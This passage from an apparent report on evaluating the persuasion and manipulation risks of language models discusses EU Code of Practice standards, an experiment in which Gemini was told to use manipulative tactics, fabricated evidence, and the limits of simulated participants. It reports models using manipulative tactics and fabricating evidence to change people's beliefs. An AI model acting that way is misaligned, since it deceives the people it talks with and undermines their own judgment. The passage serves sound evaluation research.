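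The safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), defines this risk as making it possible to distort, in a calculated way, what whole populations or powerful individuals believe and do, through means such as persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. It gives particular attention to long conversations and to influence that people can't reasonably detect. Akbulut and colleagues read the Act and the code as defining manipulation mainly by its outcomes. That reading fits Article 5 better than it fits the code, which also names the means and lists a tendency to manipulate or deceive as a separate source of risk.

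The four-group experiment doesn't measure either kind of harm directly. A cue effect of 6 points with flawed arguments shows that a claim about experts can influence people. Whether using the cue is manipulative depends partly on whether that claim is true, and whether the outcome is harmful depends on what happens to people who support the charge. Fabricated evidence is the clearest reason to keep these questions separate, because it can be manipulative even when it persuades people entirely through their own careful thinking.

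Counting a model's manipulative tactics doesn't show whether they persuade people. When Akbulut and colleagues told Gemini to use such tactics, the share of its policy replies that contained one rose from 8.8% to 30.3%, but participants' attitudes and behaviour on policy questions changed no more than they did without the instruction. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less persuasion, and attacks on other groups with more. This is weak evidence about the tactics' effects, because the experiment didn't control when the model used them and the analysis didn't correct for the many comparisons. An experiment that randomly assigned people to read sound or flawed arguments, with or without a given tactic, would show whether the tactic persuades them and whether it makes them less sensitive to bad reasoning.

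An evaluator who assigns the model its arguments learns how people respond to them, but not how often the model would use them unprompted. A full report therefore needs a second set of conversations in which the model pursues its goal without assigned arguments, and coders count its flawed arguments, false claims and manipulative tactics. A model that rarely fabricates evidence but is very persuasive when it does poses a different problem from one that often fabricates evidence without persuading anyone.

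The code also sets standards for the evaluation. Internal validity, which means that the results are accurate within the experiment, requires large enough samples, control of confounding variables and coders who don't know which condition each participant was in. For external validity, which means that the results are a fair guide to behaviour outside the experiment, the evaluator should describe how paid participants discussing an assigned policy differ from people who consult a chatbot about their own affairs. Data from real use could help. At a meeting in July 2026, the EU's AI Office discussed combining such data with evaluations done before release, according to CADE Project's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

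### Why simulated participants can't yet replace people

A study with 2,000 people is expensive, so a developer who wants results for every new version of a model may be tempted to have a second language model play the participants. The simulated Ruth would read the arguments, reply, list her thoughts and rate the road charge, all for a few pence.

The persuading model behaves differently with simulated people. Akbulut and colleagues also generated artificial policy conversations, in which the model used manipulative tactics more often than in the real ones, whether or not it had instructions to use them. They think this is probably because simulated participants interact differently from real ones. Artificial conversations can therefore mislead even an evaluator who only wants to count the tactics in the model's messages.

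Simulated and real people can also respond differently to the same persuader. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, OpenAI's o3 had to get a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals by revealing selected facts. One target was a program that changed its choice only when the facts suited its assigned values. o3 did no better than chance with this program when it had to find out those values for itself. But with human targets, o3 was more persuasive than human persuaders. Testing o3 only on the program would therefore have badly underestimated its ability to persuade people.

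This evidence about simulated participants is indirect, because the target was a simple program designed to ignore rhetoric, not a language model imitating a person. But it shows what goes wrong when a simulation leaves out the weaknesses that make real people persuadable. A language model playing Ruth might have the same fault and would quite possibly spot the bus lanes at once, while the Nijmegen students almost never mentioned the flaws in what they read.

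Language models are also imperfect judges of what persuades people. In *A Hybrid Theory and Data-driven Approach to Persuasion Detection*, Hoang, Ransom and colleagues (2025) tested three models on pairs of comments from an online forum where people invite others to change their views. In each pair, one comment had changed the original poster's mind and the other hadn't. The models picked the right one 57% to 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

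Those were fairly small open models from 2024, and newer ones may do better. Accuracy also rose as high as 83% when Hoang and colleagues had the models rate features of each comment, such as how interesting it was, and trained a separate classifier on thousands of real outcomes. So models can help predict persuasion once researchers have data from people to train on. But predicting which comment will win doesn't show whether it won through its arguments, and a classifier trained on forum posts may not work for conversations about road charges.

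Simulated participants can't supply the attitudes the study measures, but they are still useful for rehearsing it. A rehearsal can show, for example, that the model repairs flawed arguments after three questions, or that the program checking its replies is too slow.

To find out whether simulated results could ever substitute for human ones, an evaluator should record them before collecting the human data, then compare the two in each of the four groups as well as on average. In the invented result, the four groups changed by 8.75 points on average. A simulation that gave 8.75 in every group would match that average but miss both the argument effect and the cue effect.
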